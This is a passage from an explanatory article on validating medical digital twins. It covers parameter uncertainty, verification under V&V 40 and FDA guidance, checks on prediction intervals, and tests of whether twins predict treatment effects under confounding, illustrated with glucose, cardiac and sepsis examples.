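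The posterior was very narrow, and 200 predictions drawn from it were indistinguishable by eye, so nothing in it showed that the parameter values were wrong. More data would have narrowed it further around the same wrong values. The one clue was that two parameters had reached the lower limit the researchers had set. When the researchers fitted the original model to data simulated from that same model, they recovered the true parameters, so the model would have passed a test on simulated patients.

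Browning and colleagues give a formula for how a parameter absorbs this kind of error. Their model assumes that resistant cells grow at the same rate with or without the drug. If the drug in fact slows them, the fitted rate is approximately an average:

fitted rate ≈ φ × (rate on drug) + (1 − φ) × (rate off drug)

φ is the fraction of time on treatment. Take an invented tumour whose resistant cells grow by 2% a day off the drug and 1% on it. If the patient has spent half the time on treatment, the fitted rate is 1.5%. The twin matches the past well, but it overestimates growth under continuous treatment, where the true rate is 1%. Browning and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated patient. The wrong model closely reproduced adaptive therapy but gave unreliable predictions for continuous and intermittent treatment.

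One possible solution is to add a correction term to the model:

measurement = model(θ) + δ + noise

If δ is flexible enough, it can compensate for any choice of θ, and the parameters become non-identifiable again. Lei and colleagues tried several forms of δ for a model of an ion channel, and the parameter estimates varied considerably with the form. The correction works better when the developer knows something about its shape, but developers rarely do. They can also compare several models with different equations. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may share a mistake. The most direct check is to test predictions on new data collected under conditions close to those of the decision.

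### Carrying the uncertainty into the decision

To use an uncertain twin, the developer draws many plausible versions of it from the posterior and simulates every treatment option in each one. The versions should also vary in any borrowed values that matter, in the starting state and, if possible, in the equations. If the treatment will change with future test results, the simulation also needs to include errors in those tests.

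Suppose the drug in the infusion example, which is toxic above 12 mg/L, is also too weak below 8 mg/L, and the doctor wants a safe level within three hours. The middle columns of the table use a clearance of 3.06 L/h. The last column lets the clearance vary according to its posterior distribution and treats the two volumes as equally likely.

| Option | Level after three hours, V = 20 L | Level after three hours, V = 60 L | Plausible twins between 8 and 12 mg/L |
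|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate to 30.6 mg/h now | 11.9 mg/L | 12.6 mg/L | 43% |
| Stop for three hours, then give 30.6 mg/h | 8.3 mg/L | 11.2 mg/L | 60% |

Pausing the infusion for three hours works for both volumes if the clearance is fixed, but it fails in about 40% of the plausible twins when the clearance varies too. This evidence is too weak to recommend the pause. Most of the risk of failure comes from uncertainty in the clearance, even though the data determine it much better than the volume, so repeating the blood test at the current infusion rate would probably help more than an experiment to measure the volume.

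The best option will nearly always differ for at least one plausible twin, so requiring the same result from all of them would rule out almost every recommendation. It is better to set a threshold in advance, such as an option being best for 95% of the plausible twins, and to make it stricter when a mistake would be serious. If no option reaches the threshold, the doctor needs to know that the data don't settle the choice and which measurement might.

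The tumour study shows that a single best fit can miss outcomes that the patient's data allow. Browning and colleagues used records from a trial of intermittent hormone therapy. For one man, the best fit predicted no relapse, but 35% of his plausible twins relapsed. For another, adaptive therapy delayed the tumour's progression compared with continuous treatment in every plausible twin. But it delayed the spread of the cancer in only about 27% of the simulations, because it keeps a larger tumour in the body. The 27% figure also depends on a rate of spread that the researchers assumed, since PSA data can't determine it.

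Even these ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. The researchers excluded 12 of the 85 men with enough data because the model couldn't fit their PSA records. For a patient like those 12, the model should output no recommendation.

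## Verifying and validating the twin for individual decisions

A twin's predictions can be wrong even when the data determine its parameters well. The code may contain a mistake, for example, or the patient may differ from everyone the developers tested the twin on. Developers look for such faults in a set order. They verify the code and then the numerical solution, validate the predictions against data they didn't use for fitting, and quantify the remaining uncertainty.

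They start with the software because fitting can hide bugs. Suppose a bug makes every concentration in the infusion model come out 10% too low. The fitting program will compensate with a clearance that is 10% too low, so the twin will match the blood tests but overestimate how long the drug stays in the body.

### Checking the software

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks whether the program correctly implements the intended algorithm. Solution verification checks how accurately that algorithm solves the equations for the quantities that matter.

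The infusion model is easy to verify because it has an exact solution. If the volume is 20 L and the nurse lowers the rate to 30.6 mg/h, the exact concentration after three hours is 11.94 mg/L. A simple program calculates the concentration in time steps, treating the rate of change as constant within each one. Its error is about 0.075 mg/L with one-hour steps, 0.036 mg/L with half-hour steps, and 0.017 mg/L with quarter-hour steps. Halving the step roughly halves the error, as it should for this algorithm, so the code is probably right. One-hour steps are also accurate enough, since the blood test's error is more than 1.5 mg/L at this concentration.

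Heart modeling software divides the muscle into a mesh of millions of small elements. Because a heart model has no exact solution to compare with, developers refine the mesh until the answer stops changing. They often do this for one patient and then use the same mesh size for everyone. Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on models of 24 patients' hearts in *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling*. They ran each model on four meshes and used the finest as the reference.

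On the second-finest mesh, the error in the simulated ECG ranged from 1.7% to 10.9% between patients. The error in how fast the electrical wave crossed the heart was below 0.14 milliseconds per centimetre in 23 of the 24 hearts and 0.46 in the other. The researchers couldn't explain the outlier. A developer who checked the mesh on only one of the 23 would have approved it, even though it was much less accurate for the remaining patient. The true errors may be larger, because even the finest mesh was coarser than what the field often calls high resolution.

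People are another source of error. In many heart models, an operator marks part of the scan by hand, and two operators may mark it differently. Galappaththige and colleagues recommend measuring how much results vary between operators and between repeated attempts by the same operator.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Developers cannot check everything, so they need a way to decide how much checking is enough. The main engineering standard for this is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for models of medical devices. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, its principle is that a model's credibility should be proportional to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

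Under V&V 40, the developer first states the question, which must be about the real world, not the model, and must be narrower than "Is the device safe?" The developer then states the context of use, including what other evidence will be available, and rates the model's risk from its influence on the decision and the consequence of an error, as in the M15 guideline for drug development.

The developer next writes a scale of increasingly rigorous checks for each credibility factor and picks a level that suits the risk. These factors include numerical error, the number of patients in the validation study and how similar they are to future patients. For numerical error in a patient-specific model, Galappaththige and colleagues suggest a scale that runs from no check, through checks on one or a few patients and then on a representative range, to an automatic check on every new patient. In 2022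 they knew of no tool that ran this automatic check.

If the developer can't collect the planned evidence, they can choose a less risky context of use (slides titled *ASME VV 40 model simulation standard*).

V&V 40 is good at showing when the evidence is too thin for an ambitious use. But it sets no passing threshold, and developers write their own scales. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) also see a large gap between such guidelines and a test that someone could run on a real twin. The standard, too, fits patients less well than devices, because an engineer can load a hip implant in many ways on a test bench, but a doctor often can't ethically vary a patient's treatment just to test a model.

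### What FDA asks for

FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (November 2023), builds on V&V 40. In an FDA webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024) explained the guidance's nine steps. In the first three, the company states the question, the context of use and the model's risk. In the next three, it plans the evidence and argues in advance that the evidence will be sufficient, ideally discussing the plan with FDA. In the last three, it gathers the evidence, judges whether the results are good enough, and writes a report.

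FDA's guidance accepts more kinds of evidence than V&V 40, which implicitly assumes new, well-controlled bench tests. Accepted evidence includes measurements in living patients or animals, comparisons with population data, and arguments that the equations are plausible. FDA recommends that every submission cover code verification, numerical error, and the model's ability to reproduce real-world behaviour. A company may address the last of these with a good fit to calibration data instead of validation. That might be reasonable for a low-risk use, but it's weak support for a twin that guides treatment, since wrong equations can fit past data closely.

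The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility any particular use requires. It covers only models based on physics or physiology, including those parts of hybrid models, and excludes standalone machine learning.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) does cover machine learning, but only when companies use it to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A learned twin that advises a doctor at the bedside would usually fall outside both documents. The 2025 document is a draft marked "not for implementation". It proposes a seven-step process in which the required evidence again depends on the context of use and the model's risk, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

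The draft was still not final in mid-2026, according to *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* in Drug Discovery News, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The delay may be partly due to turnover at the agency. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

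### One heart model, two uses

The evidence a model needs depends on its context of use. A cardiologist might use the heart models described at the start, which show where to burn tissue to stop a dangerous rhythm, as a second opinion or as the only source of targets, as in the small Johns Hopkins trial. The table applies the V&V 40 scheme to both uses. The standard leaves the levels of evidence to the developer, and those in the table are one reasonable choice.

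| | Second opinion | Only source of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The cardiologist maps the heart with a catheter, picks targets, then compares them with the model's | The cardiologist burns only where the model indicates |
| Influence on the decision | Low to medium | High |
| Consequence of an error | The rhythm returns or healthy muscle is lost, and the patient could die | The same |
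| Numerical error | Check a few hearts | Check a wide range of hearts, or every new one |
| Operator differences | One operator repeats some scans | Several operators process the same scans independently |
| Validation | Compare predicted electrical activity with recordings from past patients | Run a prospective study of whether burning these targets stops the rhythm |
| Uncertainty | Show how far each target could move | Give no targets if they change within the scan's margin of error |

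An error has the same consequence in both columns. The second opinion needs less evidence only because the cardiologist has another way to notice a mistake, and this protection can disappear. If cardiologists see the model's targets first, or spend less time mapping because they trust the model, the model gradually becomes the only source of targets. A developer who claims the lower risk should therefore record how often the model changes the cardiologist's plan.

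Galappaththige and colleagues distinguish between validating the tool's final output and validating an intermediate result, such as the path of the electrical wave. A model could predict that path correctly in a normal heartbeat and still miss the circuit that sustains the arrhythmia. Some studies compare the model's targets with those that cardiologists chose. This can reveal absurd targets, but it can't show that the model is better than the cardiologists, because any improvement would count as a disagreement.

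### From the group to the patient

Galappaththige and colleagues also showed that a conclusion can hold for a group even when the numbers behind it are useless for individual members. They used the same 24 hearts to recheck a published finding that a pacemaker stimulating the heart close to a scar, rather than further away, creates more tissue in which neighbouring areas recover at very different times. These differences can set off an arrhythmia.

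One doubtful input was the border zone, the damaged but living tissue around a scar, because its edge is hard to see on a scan. The researchers made each patient's border zone 0.5 mm thinner or 1 mm thicker. In one heart, this changed the zone's volume from 0.73 cubic centimetres to 0.29 or 2.33. They tried a million random combinations of the thin, original and thick versions across the 24 patients, and pacing near the scar was significantly worse in every combination. But the amount of risky tissue in each heart changed so much that they judged this measure unreliable for decisions about one patient.

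Independent errors tend to cancel across a group but not for an individual, and errors that all the patients share don't cancel even in a group. When the researchers made the electrical wave 20% faster in every heart, the difference between the two pacing sites was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant when they used a lower threshold for risky tissue.

A validation study for individual decisions therefore has to be stricter than one for group averages. The developer should record each prediction in advance, along with the time it was made and the software version. Otherwise it's easy to adjust a setting after seeing a bad result and count the improved fit as a prediction.

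The developer should also split each patient's data by time. If the developer holds back a random fifth of a glucose sensor's readings for testing, most of them will fall within minutes of a training reading, and drawing a line between neighbouring training readings would predict them well. Fitting the twin to the first week and predicting the second is a much harder test and closer to real use. Any part of the twin learned from other people, such as a prior or a neural network, also needs testing on people whose data were not used to build it.

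Some of those people should come from other hospitals. In a common method for heart scans, an analyst picks an area of healthy muscle, and the software labels anything two to three standard deviations brighter than that area as border zone. A different scanner or analyst can therefore move the edge of the zone. The scans behind the 24 hearts had a resolution of about a millimetre within each slice, but the slices were 8 to 20 mm thick. A test at a new hospital should use that hospital's own scanner and staff, because clean images prepared by the developer would hide these problems.

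### Do the intervals contain the outcomes?

A twin that reports uncertainty makes a claim that anyone can test by counting. Suppose it makes 200 predictions, each with a 90% interval. About 180 of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If the predictions are independent, chance alone moves this count by a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2

so anything from about 172 to 188 is unremarkable. A count of 150 is seven standard deviations too low. The twin's intervals contain only 75% of the outcomes, so it is overconfident. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals would have to be about 43% wider to contain 90%.

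A doctor who trusted those intervals would expect the patient's actual value to fall outside them in one case out of ten, but it would do so in one out of four. If the doctor judged a dose safe only when the whole interval lay below the toxic level, many more patients than expected would exceed that level.

A count of 199 would also be a fault, because the intervals would be wider than necessary. A predicted glucose range of 20 to 600 mg/dL would contain nearly any outcome but would be too wide to guide a decision. The developer should therefore report the width of the intervals as well as the count.

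A twin can reach exactly 180 successes and still fail some patients completely. If the 200 predictions come from 20 patients, with ten each, the twin could be right every time for 18 patients and wrong every time for the other two. The developer should therefore count successes separately for each patient and for the situations that matter most, such as low glucose. With ten predictions per patient, though, the count is very rough. Even a well-calibrated twin would have seven or fewer successes out of ten in about 7% of patients.

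A one-time procedure such as cardiac ablation gives only one outcome per patient, which is not enough to check the twin's uncertainty intervals for that patient. Confidence in those intervals has to come from outcomes in similar patients.

### Errors patient by patient

Average errors can mislead in the same way. The table shows invented errors in predicted glucose for two twins, each tested four times on the same two patients. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

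| | Ana's errors (mg/dL) | Ben's errors (mg/dL) | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twin | +20, +20, +20, +20 | −20, −20, −20, −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Second twin | +20, −20, −20, +20 | −20, +20, −20, +20 | 0 | 20 |

Both twins have an average error of zero, but the first is biased for each patient. Every prediction it makes is off by 20 units, always in the same direction for the same patient. If it sets insulin doses, Ana will get too much insulin at every meal and Ben too little. The second twin's errors are just as large, but their direction varies from meal to meal.

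The average size of the error shows that something is wrong but doesn't distinguish between the two twins. Only the average signed error for each patient does, which is useful because the twins need different fixes. The developer could correct the first twin by subtracting 20 from Ana's predictions and adding 20 to Ben's. The second twin probably needs better data or a better model.

A report on a validation study should therefore show the distribution of errors across patients, including the worst ones. It should also show how much the twin improves on a simple baseline for each patient. A common summary is

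skill = 1 − (twin's mean squared error) / (baseline's mean squared error)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. If the twin's typical error is 18 mg/dL and the baseline's is 20 mg/dL, the skill is 1 − 18²/20² = 0.19. That might justify using the twin, but if its skill is negative for 30 of 100 patients, those 30 would be better off with the baseline.

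### When the twin should refuse

Some patients will be unlike anyone in the validation study, so the developer needs to decide beforehand when the twin should give no recommendation. Sensible reasons include a measurement outside the tested range, data too old for the decision, a poor fit to the patient's data, and a condition the equations don't cover.

A tool's recommendation may also change within the range of measurement error. Galappaththige and colleagues give the example of a tool that advises whether to implant a defibrillator. If an input is measured as a ± δ, and the tool recommends the implant at a + δ but not at a − δ, it isn't reliable for that patient. They note that most tools don't run this check on new patients because it takes too many simulations. A developer could at least try the highest and lowest plausible values of the most important inputs, although that can miss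 problems caused by combinations of inputs.

The rule for when a twin gives no prediction also needs testing. A twin that excludes the hardest 40% of patients will look very accurate for the rest. The developer should report how many patients the rule excluded and who they were, and check whether the twin's predictions for them would have been less accurate. If not, the rule excludes people for no benefit.

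### A twin that keeps changing

Besides updates, the National Academies committee lists other changes that can undermine earlier checks of a twin, including new sensors, a new decision, and a patient whose condition moves far from anything the developers tested. Willcox and Segundo say that twins updated in real time need continual verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, but that this isn't yet computationally feasible.

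One way around the problem is to validate the procedure that produces the fitted models instead of each fitted model. Laboratories similarly validate a blood test once and then use it on thousands of samples. Galappaththige and colleagues take this approach to clinical tools, which they treat as workflows for use on new patients. For a twin, the workflow includes the equations, the prior, the rule for updating, the rate at which it forgets old data, and the rules for refusing. The developer freezes all of these and replays past patients' records in order, saving each prediction before the software receives the next measurement. This estimates how well the procedure works over time in similar patients.

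A procedure can work well in general and still fail for one person, as the outlier in the mesh study shows. Galappaththige and colleagues therefore also describe personalised model validation, in which the software fits the model to some of the new patient's data and tests it on the rest before making any recommendation. They knew of no tool that did this automatically, although one published method for the heart's upper chambers lets an operator do it. Personalised validation has two drawbacks. The data held back for testing can't improve the fit, unless the developer refits afterwards and so uses a model that nobody has tested. The available data also usually describe an intermediate result, such as the path of the electrical wave, because the treatment hasn't happened yet.

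For a twin with frequent updates, part of this check takes almost no extra work, because each new measurement tests the prediction made before it. The developer could, for example, suspend the twin's advice whenever three of the last five outcomes fall outside their 90% prediction intervals. If the intervals are right and the errors independent, this happens by chance in less than 1% of any given set of five predictions. Over hundreds of updates there will be some false alarms, and the rule will respond to a sudden change in the patient only after several bad predictions. Checking this way is still much better than relying on a study from two years ago. Willcox and Segundo are probably right about full continual checking, but this simple part of it is feasible now.

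If the developer changes the procedure itself, for example by retraining a neural network, rewriting the update rule or switching to another sensor, the earlier validation may no longer apply, and the developer should repeat the replay on past patients before release. Regulators have a related idea, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and their tests in advance. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans among the device centre's priorities.

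Acting on a twin's advice also makes the twin harder to validate. Suppose a twin predicts that a woman's glucose will fall to 55 mg/dL, so she eats some sugar, and her glucose stays at 90. The prediction looks wrong by 35 mg/dL, although her glucose might have fallen to 55 without the sugar. If the developer refits the twin to this result without recording the sugar, the twin will underestimate her sensitivity to insulin, and its next warning may come too late. The developer should therefore record what the patient did and compare the outcome with the twin's prediction for that action.

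## Testing whether the twin predicts the effect of treatment

A developer who compares a patient's outcome with the twin's prediction for what the patient did tests only one of the predictions behind the decision. A patient choosing between 6 and 8 units of insulin needs a correct prediction for each dose, but she can take only one.

Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, therefore treat accurate forecasting as necessary but not sufficient to show that a twin predicts the effect of treatment. They add that even the outcome of the chosen treatment is often only partly known, because patients miss visits, drop out or switch treatments.

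### How good forecasts can hide a wrong treatment effect

The main obstacle is confounding, in which something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals or when their glucose is already high, so a model can learn to associate insulin with high glucose.

In an invented example, each gram of carbohydrate raises a woman's glucose by 3 mg/dL over two hours, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 20 mg/dL. She always takes one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate.

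| | Carbohydrate | Insulin | Change in glucose after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meal | 20 g | 2 units | +20 mg/dL |
| Large meal | 60 g | 6 units | +60 mg/dL |

A model could fit these records perfectly with the rule that glucose rises by 10 mg/dL for every unit of insulin. Its forecasts would be right as long as she kept to her usual doses. But a program that used this rule to keep her glucose low after the large meal would recommend no insulin. The program would predict no rise, but her glucose would rise by 180 mg/dL.

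Adding carbohydrate to the model doesn't solve the problem, because three rules now fit equally well:

- rise = 10 × units
- rise = 1 × grams
- rise = 3 × grams − 20 × units

Only the last rule gives the true effect of insulin. The rules all fit the woman's records equally well unless she sometimes departs from her usual ratio.

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, found much the same thing with real data. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of one patient's records, one with an extra first layer designed to help it separate the effects of insulin and food. The networks were similarly accurate, with a typical error at 30 minutes of 21.7 mg/dL with the layer and 21.4 without it. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, which indicated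 that the network without the layer associated insulin with rising glucose.

In a simulation fitted to the patient's data, they also used both networks to calculate correction doses of insulin after five of the patient's meals. The network without the layer never produced a recommendation for insulin. With the other network's 30-minute forecasts, the share of simulated time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 60.9% to 80.7%.

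This result came from one patient, and the improvement was only simulated. SHAP isn't a decisive test either. The review *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (2026) warns that such explanations aren't causal and can be unstable when inputs are correlated, as insulin and carbohydrate are. A more direct check is to change the dose in the model and see which way the prediction moves.

### A dose-response test of neural twins

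Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, ran this check on neural networks for 25 people with type 1 diabetes. Thirteen came from a University of Manchester study and 12 from an American dataset, OhioT1DM. The researchers trained separate networks for each person on the first 60% of their record, starting each network from five random points, and tested them on the last 20%. They finalized the method using the Manchester data before applying it to the Ohio data.

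The simplest network, which had no physiological constraints, was the most accurate. Its typical error when predicting glucose five minutes ahead was 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 mg/dL in Ohio. For longer forecasts, the networks used their own predictions as inputs, and the researchers compared them with a baseline that repeats the last glucose reading.

| Typical error (mg/dL) | Manchester, 60 min | Manchester, 120 min | Ohio, 60 min | Ohio, 120 min |
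|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 41.1 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
| Unconstrained network | 43.0 | 64.2 | 40.2 | 67.9 |
| Physiology-guided network | 46.3 | 69.3 | 52.1 | 72.5 |

Repeating the last glucose value gave a lower prediction error than every neural model at 60 and 120 minutes in both groups. This baseline predicts the same glucose whatever the dose, so a developer who chose among these methods by error alone would pick one that can't represent the effect of treatment.

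Training the networks to predict only one step ahead caused part of their disadvantage. When the researchers retrained the unconstrained network on longer forecasts, its error at 120 minutes fell to 60.1 and 63.5 mg/dL, which was still no better than the baseline. The researchers didn't test networks that predict all the time points at once, which may do better.

For the dose-response audit, they picked ten moments from each person's test data. At each one, they added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units to the model's input for active insulin and ran the model forward for two hours. They then calculated how much the predicted glucose changed per extra unit. A negative number means the model correctly predicts that more insulin lowers glucose.

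The researchers trained the physiology-guided network with some of the glucose readings hidden, so that it couldn't rely on them too heavily. They also penalised it whenever more insulin raised its glucose prediction or more carbohydrate lowered it. The unconstrained network had neither feature. Removing the features one at a time showed which of them mattered.

| Network | Manchester (mg/dL per unit) | Ohio (mg/dL per unit) |
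|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −1.98 | −0.52 |
| Hidden readings and penalty | −5.24 | −3.37 |
| Hidden readings, no penalty | +0.07 | +1.70 |
| Penalty, no hidden readings | −7.06 | −7.27 |

Without the penalty, the network with hidden readings responded in the wrong direction on average, and for 11 of the 25 people. The unconstrained network, which was the most accurate, responded weakly in the right direction on average, but in the wrong direction for six people. With both the penalty and hidden readings, only one person's model responded in the wrong direction. The advantage over the unconstrained network was statistically significant in Ohio but not in Manchester, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

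Ibrahim and colleagues call the audit a preliminary screening step and state that the results are not dosing advice. Predicting the correct direction of a response doesn't show that the predicted size or timing is right. The audit is also easier for the constrained networks than it looks, because the penalty trains them to do almost exactly what the audit measures.

The size of the network's predicted response to insulin looks wrong. According to the Manchester participants' own records, one unit lowers glucose by 32 mg/dL on average, with a range from 14 to 73. The physiology-guided network predicted a fall of about 5. Some of the gap is due to the two-hour limit, since insulin works for longer than that. But taken literally, the network's prediction means that lowering glucose by 100 mg/dL would take 19 units, when the average participant would need about three. The predicted response also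 correlated only weakly with each person's recorded sensitivity (0.16), and this correlation could easily be due to chance.

### What a correct twin would have to predict

Cornish and colleagues give a precise definition of the property that the audit only partly tests. A twin is interventionally correct if

distribution of the twin's outcomes, given x₀ and a = distribution of X(a), given X₀ = x₀

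for practically every starting condition x₀ and for every sequence of treatments a. X(a) stands for what would happen to real patients if they received a. If the twin gives people with a certain history a 30% chance of low glucose after 8 units, then about 30% of such people should have low glucose when they take 8 units.

The definition doesn't require the twin to predict which patients will have a given outcome. Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same history, 60 would survive without a drug and 70 with it. The drug might save 10 patients and harm none, or it might save 30 and kill 20. An interventionally correct twin would predict 60% and 70% in both cases. A trial couldn't distinguish the two cases either, because nobody can be both treated and untreated. Farzi and colleagues point out that treatment choices generally rely on averages for patients with the same history, so this limitation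 matters less than it might seem. It still means that a developer shouldn't claim to know what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment.

A developer can't use records of ordinary care to establish that a twin is interventionally correct without making further assumptions. Cornish and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how many records there are. Their example is a twin of a car. Drivers with worn brake pads avoid braking hard because the car would skid, and nobody records the state of the pads. The records therefore suggest that hard braking always works, so a twin that is right only for new pads looks accurate. Doctors may similarly withhold a harsh treatment from patients who look frail, without recording how frail they look.

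### How records can still refute a twin

The same records can show that some predictions are impossible. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 60% of patients, and 70% of those patients survived. If everyone had received it,

survival = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × s = 0.42 + 0.4s

where s is the unknown share of the untreated patients who would have survived with the treatment. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so survival lies between 42% and 82%. The economist Charles Manski published this kind of bound in 1990.

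A twin that predicts 90% survival is wrong, because s would have to be 1.2, and a proportion can't exceed 1. A twin that predicts 60% needs s to be 0.45, which is possible, so the records neither refute nor confirm it. A twin that predicts 70% would match the treated patients' survival rate exactly, but the true figure could be anywhere in the range the records allow.

More records make the two ends of the range more certain but don't narrow it, because its width always equals the share of patients who didn't get the treatment. With 50 patients, the upper end has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points (one-sided, at 95% confidence), so the test wouldn't refute even the prediction of 90%. With 500 patients, the margin is about 3 points, and the test would refute that prediction.

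Without further assumptions, we also can't use the bounds to determine which treatment is better, because the range of possible effects always includes zero. If half of the untreated patients survived, survival with nobody treated would be between 20% and 80%. Treatment could then lower survival by as much as 38 percentage points or raise it by as much as 62.

Clinicians usually make a series of decisions, and few patients receive exactly the sequence a developer wants to test, so the simple bounds soon become very wide. Cornish and colleagues derived bounds for subgroups defined partly by patients' measurements during treatment. These bounds are narrower when most patients in a subgroup receive the same course of treatment.

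### The test of the Pulse Physiology Engine

The researchers applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The test covered the first four hours of each stay. For each hour, they sorted the doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure into 25 combinations. They used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and the rest to test them.

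Each hypothesis concerned one quantity in one group of patients on one sequence of treatments. The hypothesis was either that Pulse's average for that quantity was at least the lower bound or that it was at most the upper bound. Some quantities, such as blood sodium, have no natural worst and best value as survival does. For these, the researchers cut off values below the 20th or above the 80th percentile of the matching patients among the 583.

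The tests rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses, with the chance of even one false rejection kept to 5%. A less cautious way of calculating the margins of error gave 281 rejections.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Blood sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Blood potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium, glucose, carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and systolic pressure | 498 | 17 |
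| Heart rate | 162 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 172 | 0 |

Many of the predictions that weren't rejected may also be wrong, by amounts that the wide bounds can't reveal, so the 85 rejections don't mean that Pulse is right 94% of the time. For each quantity with rejections, the errors went in a consistent direction. For example, Pulse's predictions were too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose.

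Comparing Pulse directly with the records could have misled a developer. In one pair of bicarbonate tests, Pulse's average was closer to the treated patients' average in the test where the bounds refuted Pulse than in the test where they didn't.

The cause of Pulse's errors is less clear. Users of the version tested could enter a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, but blood chemistry and skin temperature started from default values. Some of the rejections may therefore come from wrong starting values rather than a wrong simulated response to treatment. Such predictions are still unsafe to rely on, but a twin fitted to each patient's blood tests might do better than a simulator given only seven facts about the patient at the start.

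### Adjusting for confounders

Most researchers working with hospital records make an extra assumption to get a more definite answer. Suppose the survival example involved 100 patients and the records showed how ill each one was.

| | Patients | Treated | Treated patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 50 | 45 | 36 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 50 | 15 | 6 (40%) |

Survival among treated patients was as high as 70% because doctors mostly treated the milder cases. Half of all patients had mild disease, and with treatment 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases survived. If severity was the only thing that influenced both treatment and survival, treating everyone would give a survival rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The twin that predicted 60% therefore looks right, and the one that predicted 70% looks wrong even though it matched the raw data.

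This adjustment requires two conditions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which in medicine means that the data contain everything clinicians use to choose treatments, as Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. Ordinary records rarely meet this condition, although they may nearly meet it where staff follow a written protocol. The second is overlap, meaning that some patients of every relevant type received each treatment. If doctors had treated nobody with severe illness, the table would not contain the 40% figure that the adjustment uses.

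A developer who doubts the first requirement can make a weaker assumption. If experts agree that between 30% and 60% of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment, the range shrinks from 42–82% to 54–66%. The prediction of 70% falls outside the narrower range, so it is refuted if the experts are right.

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, tested adjustment by estimating how much weight simulated patients on a weight-loss drug would have lost after 78 weeks if they had stopped the drug at six months. The true average loss was about 4% of body weight, and four twins fitted to the same data underestimated it by 0.06 to 1.37 percentage points. Cao then corrected each twin's estimate with a second model of which patients stop treatment, which brought all four within 0.05 points of the true value. The simulation was designed to meet both requirements, so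 it shows that the method works when they are met, but not how often they are met.

### Relying on physiological equations

Developers of mechanistic twins can reply that their equations already rule out absurd answers. For instance, the insulin term in the minimal model can only lower glucose. Equations also help where there are no data. About a tenth of Cao's simulated patients had lost a lot of weight early and had no side effects, and none of them stopped the drug at six months. Any prediction of what would happen if such patients stopped then has to come from something other than data on them, such as equations.

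Cao let the equations be wrong by a stated amount and calculated the full range of predictions that fitted the data. With no error allowed, the equations didn't fit the data in any run. When the allowed error was half its true size, the range was about 2.2 percentage points wide, and when it was twice the true size, about 3.0. The true weight loss was 5.7%. The equations therefore narrowed the answer considerably but didn't determine it exactly, and with real patients nobody knows the true size of the error.

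This approach works only if the model's equations still hold under the new treatment, and a good fit under the old treatment doesn't show that they do. The fitted heart cell model in the section on identifiability matched its data closely but failed when the researchers simulated a drug. In *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) write that hybrid models can also quickly lose the causal basis their equations provide as developers make the neural part more flexible. They counter this by also training the model to rank treatments in an order that experts already know. This protects the ranking, but it can't determine the size of an effect that nobody has measured.

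### Testing against randomised data

A randomised trial avoids confounding, so a developer can use a completed one to test a twin. The developer gives the twin each participant's pre-treatment measurements and records its predictions for both treatments, then groups participants by predicted effect and compares the trial's two arms within each group.

Matching the trial's overall result is a weak test, because a risk score combined with the average effect can match it too. The twins of Maria and Peter made a stronger prediction, that the same drug would cut a 12% risk to 8% in patients like her and raise it to 15% in patients like him. A trial would need about 1,800 patients like Maria and 4,100 like Peter to have an 80% chance of detecting these differences.

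Testing whether a twin predicts the effect of treatment requires a large randomised trial of the same treatments, in similar patients, that collected the measurements the twin uses as inputs. Few trials record that much detail. If the twin will advise on a series of decisions, the trial should ideally have randomised the later decisions as well as the first. Even so, such trials provide the best evidence available for most treatments, because randomisation removes the need to guess what doctors knew when they chose each patient's treatment.

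### Switching treatments within one patient

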